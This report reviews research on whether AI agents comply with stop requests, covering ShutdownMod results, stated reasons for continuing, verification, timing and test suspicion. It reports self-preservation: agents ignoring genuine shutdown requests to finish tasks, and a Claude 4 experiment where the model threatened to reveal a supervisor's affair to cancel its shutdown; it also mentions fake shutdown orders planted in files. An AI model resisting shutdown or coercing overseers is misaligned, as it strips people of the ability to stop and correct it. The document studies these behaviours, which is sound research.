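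These rates are far below the 100% we would expect from an agent that maximised only task completion and could ignore the request. They are still high enough to matter for agents that people use all day. At the Terminal-Bench rate, an operator who sent 1,000 stop requests could expect agents to ignore about 36.

Stopping was also unusually easy. The model only had to reply with a particular word, and nothing shut down. Biyani and colleagues blocked any task commands that the models issued, so a model's attempt to continue revealed what it was trying to do but didn't advance the task.

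Only 17% of the non-compliant responses to shutdown requests on SWE-bench, and 29% on Terminal-Bench, explicitly postponed or rejected the shutdown. In most of the others, the model just issued its next command. On SWE-chat, about 70% of non-compliant responses explicitly postponed or rejected the shutdown.

### Refusing a request known to be genuine

Uncertainty about whether a stop request is real gives a model a reason to continue that is unrelated to the coffee argument. The signature check was meant to remove this uncertainty, but some models verified the request and still didn't stop. Successful checks preceded 61% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench.

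The SWE-chat figure is high partly because models checked the signature in 74% of SWE-chat tests. Based on the published rates, models failed to comply about 1.1% of the time after a successful check and about 2.0% without one. The corresponding rates are 0.3% and 2.2% on SWE-bench, and 0.9% and 6.0% on Terminal-Bench. Models chose whether to check, so checking may not have caused the difference. Models already inclined to obey may have been more likely to check.

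Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the non-compliant responses by the reason given. These are the main categories:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The model accepts the request but registers a postponement | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
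| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

The first two reasons are the ones the coffee robot would give. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Together, the two reasons account for between a quarter and a third of the non-compliant responses in each collection, or about 0.2% of all tests on SWE-bench, 1.0% on Terminal-Bench and 0.5% on SWE-chat.

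Current models do produce the reasoning in the coffee argument, but they rarely act on it after a clear request to stop. The true rate could be higher, because half of the non-compliant SWE-bench responses gave no explanation, or lower, because a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

Some non-compliant responses did not show resistance to stopping. Qwen disregarded 18% of plain stop requests on SWE-chat, the highest rate for any request in that collection. But across all models, in 46% of the non-compliant responses to that request with a labelled reason, the model agreed to stop and then chose the command for postponing. In other responses, the model misread the purpose of the request. After a warning that it had nearly used up its token budget and must stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

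Models complied most often when the request said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the agent's changes. Non-compliance was 0.5% on SWE-bench, 1.1% on Terminal-Bench and 0.3% on SWE-chat, the lowest rate for any of the six requests on each. This is like telling the coffee robot that nobody wants coffee any more, so a model that is trying to help has no reason to continue. But the requests differ in several ways at once, so Biyani and colleagues treat the ranking as descriptive. An emergency order from a "human overseer" produced nearly as little non-compliance on two of the three collections.

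### When the model can't check who is asking

Without the signature check, non-compliance rose from 0.8% to roughly 7% on average on SWE-bench, and from 3.6% to roughly 17% on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 always complied on Terminal-Bench when it could verify the request, but disregarded 23% of requests when it couldn't. It disregarded the token-budget warning 70% of the time.

A change in scoring exaggerates the contrast between runs with and without verification. In the main tests, an empty or garbled reply that neither stopped nor continued the work didn't count as non-compliance. In the runs without verification, any reply that didn't register a decision to stop counted against the model. How often models registered a stop is a fairer comparison. Without verification, this fell from 97% to about 93% on SWE-bench and from 90% to about 83% on Terminal-Bench, so failures roughly doubled. DeepSeek,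 though, registered a stop more often on Terminal-Bench without verification (93%) than with it (72%).

A coffee robot that obeyed every unverified request to stop would be as easy for a stranger to control as for its owner. The researchers also hid fake shutdown orders in files and search results that the models read while working, where the right response was to keep going. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 fake orders, Grok for 15, Fable for one and Qwen for none. Some apparent resistance in these tests may therefore be caution that people would want in other circumstances.

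### Early and late requests

On the coffee errand, the gain from ignoring a stop request was highest just before delivery and fell to zero afterwards. ShutdownMod is one of the few tests that can be compared with this prediction, because it interrupts jobs at many points. For SWE-chat, the table gives the first, middle and last fifths of the part the researchers sampled. The other rows give tenths of the whole recording.

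| Test | Early | Just past halfway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 4.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| SWE-bench, no verification | 2.3% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, no verification | 14.8% | 16.9% | 22.9% |

SWE-bench fits the prediction best. Its rate nearly quadruples, whereas the coffee robot's gain from ignoring a request rose by only a tenth. The larger rise could still be consistent with the theory, because an agent may have little idea at the start whether it can fix a difficult bug. If its chance of success rises from 30% to 90% during the job, its gain from ignoring a request triples.

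The details support the prediction less clearly. DeepSeek accounts for nearly three quarters of the rise on SWE-bench. The share of responses that described the work as nearly finished rose from zero early in a job to 0.24% in the last tenth, but the share that carried on without giving any reason rose more, from 0.05% to 0.77%. Those responses may reflect the same goal of finishing the job, or the agent may just be continuing the pattern of a long record of commands.

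On Terminal-Bench, the share of stop requests that models disregarded rises slightly to a peak around the middle of the run and then falls. Much of the fall comes from Qwen, which often suspected that early requests were fake. It disregarded 22% of requests in the first tenth of the run but only 3% in the last. Suspicion can't explain the whole pattern, because responses in which the model put the task first or called it nearly finished also rose and then fell. They made up 0.7% of the total in the first tenth, 1.9% just past halfway and 0.35% in the last tenth. If the agent had often finished the real work by the last tenth, the late fall would match the drop that LeCun predicted after the coffee arrives. That explanation is speculative because Biyani and colleagues measured position by counting messages and didn't record how much work was left.

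Although the average on SWE-chat was flat, Qwen complied slightly more often towards the end, while Kimi and DeepSeek complied less often. The runs without verification do rise late in both collections, but each figure is based on only about 200 to 260 responses, and the Terminal-Bench rate was back down to 14.3% in the second-last tenth.

Together, the results weakly support the prediction. A better test would stop agents at known distances from the goal, such as when one of ten problems remains, and ask them to estimate how likely they were to succeed.

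### Whether the models suspected a test

Gemini often wondered whether the shutdown notice in the maths experiment was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33% of the runs where it was given no warning and failed to comply, and in 89% of the rarer failures where it was given one. Such suspicion might have caused some of the resistance, since a model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may see getting round the shutdown as the solution. It might also have caused some of the compliance, since a model that recognises a safety test could stop because it thinks the testers want it to.

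To gauge how easily their tests could be recognized as tests, Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat, the average was 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 once the transcript included the request and the model's response.

The SWE-chat tests scored 0.79, and the same judges gave an average of 0.81 to a separate set of transcripts from real use. By this measure, the tests look about as natural as real conversations, so low non-compliance on SWE-chat is more reassuring than on the two benchmarks. But the scores don't show what the tested models believed, and a model could have recognised the test without mentioning it. The results therefore don't establish what models do when they are sure that the work is real.

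### Prevention and goals from training

In ShutdownMod, the shutdown request always arrives. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism where the agent can reach it, as Schlatter and colleagues did. But even in the maths experiments, the model received a notice before it could act on the shutdown. Neither experiment tests whether a model would behave like the robot that disables its switch in the office because someone *might* want to use it later.

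Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment that comes closer. Researchers gave the company's Claude 4 model fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, a drastic attempt at prevention. But a planned replacement is quite different from an interruption to a ten-minute errand. One commenter on the DeepMind write-up also took Anthropic's research to show that models resist shutdown even without a specific goal. If so, an unfinished task can't be the whole explanation.

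Other researchers have studied survival separately from any unfinished task. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) reports that Migliarini and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preservation bias by swapping the roles in decisions about replacing software. This kind of test helps show whether models favour themselves, whereas the coffee robot favours itself only when doing so helps it fetch the coffee.

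The goals in the maths and coding experiments all came from the user's instructions. A model might also pick up goals during training, and a sentence in the prompt might not override those as easily. Davaripour mentions an older questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a job.

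A commenter on the DeepMind write-up suggested testing a conflict between shutdown and a goal the model had been trained to pursue. The team member who replied expected more resistance in that case. Biyani and colleagues propose a similar test on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The coffee robot version would compare a robot that fetches coffee because its owner has just asked with one trained to value deliveries for their own sake. The first might stop as soon as its owner tells it to, while the second might treat the instruction as an obstacle.
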